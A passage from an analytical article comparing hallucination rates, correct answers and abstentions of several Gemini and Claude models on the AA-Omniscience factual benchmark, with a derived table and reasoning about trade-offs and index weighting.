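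Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of about 4 percent at its medium reasoning setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45 percent of questions correctly. If Carbon's accuracy is at least 45 percent, it gets at most 2.3 percent of all questions wrong.

More complete figures exist for Carbon's high reasoning setting, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The same article covers Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous model, and Claude Opus 5.5. In this table, the last three columns are calculated from the published scores:

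| Model and setting | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Neither | Share of attempted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 67 | 57% (calculated) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 48 | 50% | 65% (calculated) | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 46 | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

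The arithmetic agrees with the definitions that Artificial Analysis published with the original test. Carbon, for example, got 58 percent of the questions right. Eleven percent of the remaining 42 percent is 4.6 percent, and subtracting that from 58 gives 53.4, which matches the published 54 allowing for rounding.

Fable's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's at the high setting, but its answers are only about twice as likely to be wrong. The rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, which makes a model that knows more look worse. Those were 21 percent of questions for Fable and 42 percent for Carbon.

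Fable gives 21 more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon at the high setting, but also about seven more wrong ones. A user would therefore prefer Carbon only if a wrong answer is nearly three times as bad as a correct answer is good.

A single model can also move along this trade-off. Carbon's hallucination rate rises from about 4 percent at medium reasoning to 11 percent at high reasoning, so its rate depends on the reasoning level as well as its training.

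An earlier pair of Google models gives a more encouraging example. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 56 percent of questions correctly with a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 55 percent correctly with a net score of 33. Per hundred questions, wrong answers fell from about 40 to 22, while correct answers fell by about one. The three-way reward had a similar effect on Llama, although the newer Gemini model may also have learned facts that made up for some of the correct answers it lost by declining more often.

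These scores don't show how a company trained its model. Google could have lowered Carbon's rate with a three-way reward, fact-checked rewards for longer answers, demonstrations of abstaining, or instructions in the prompt. Anthropic could have used the same methods on Fable and chosen a lower break-even point. Developers also have mixed incentives on this test. Artificial Analysis weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10 percent of its overall Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination at 5 percent. If the index adds the two percentages in those proportions, Fable earns about 10.1 of the 15 available points and Carbon at the high setting earns about 10.3.

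The scores also don't show how many of Carbon's abstentions were needless. A tester could check by telling Carbon to give its best guess on the 37 percent of questions where it gave neither a right nor a wrong answer. If it got almost all of them wrong, then almost all of its abstentions were justified. If it got a third of them right, it had been withholding about 12 correct answers per hundred questions, which is more than half of its gap with Fable.
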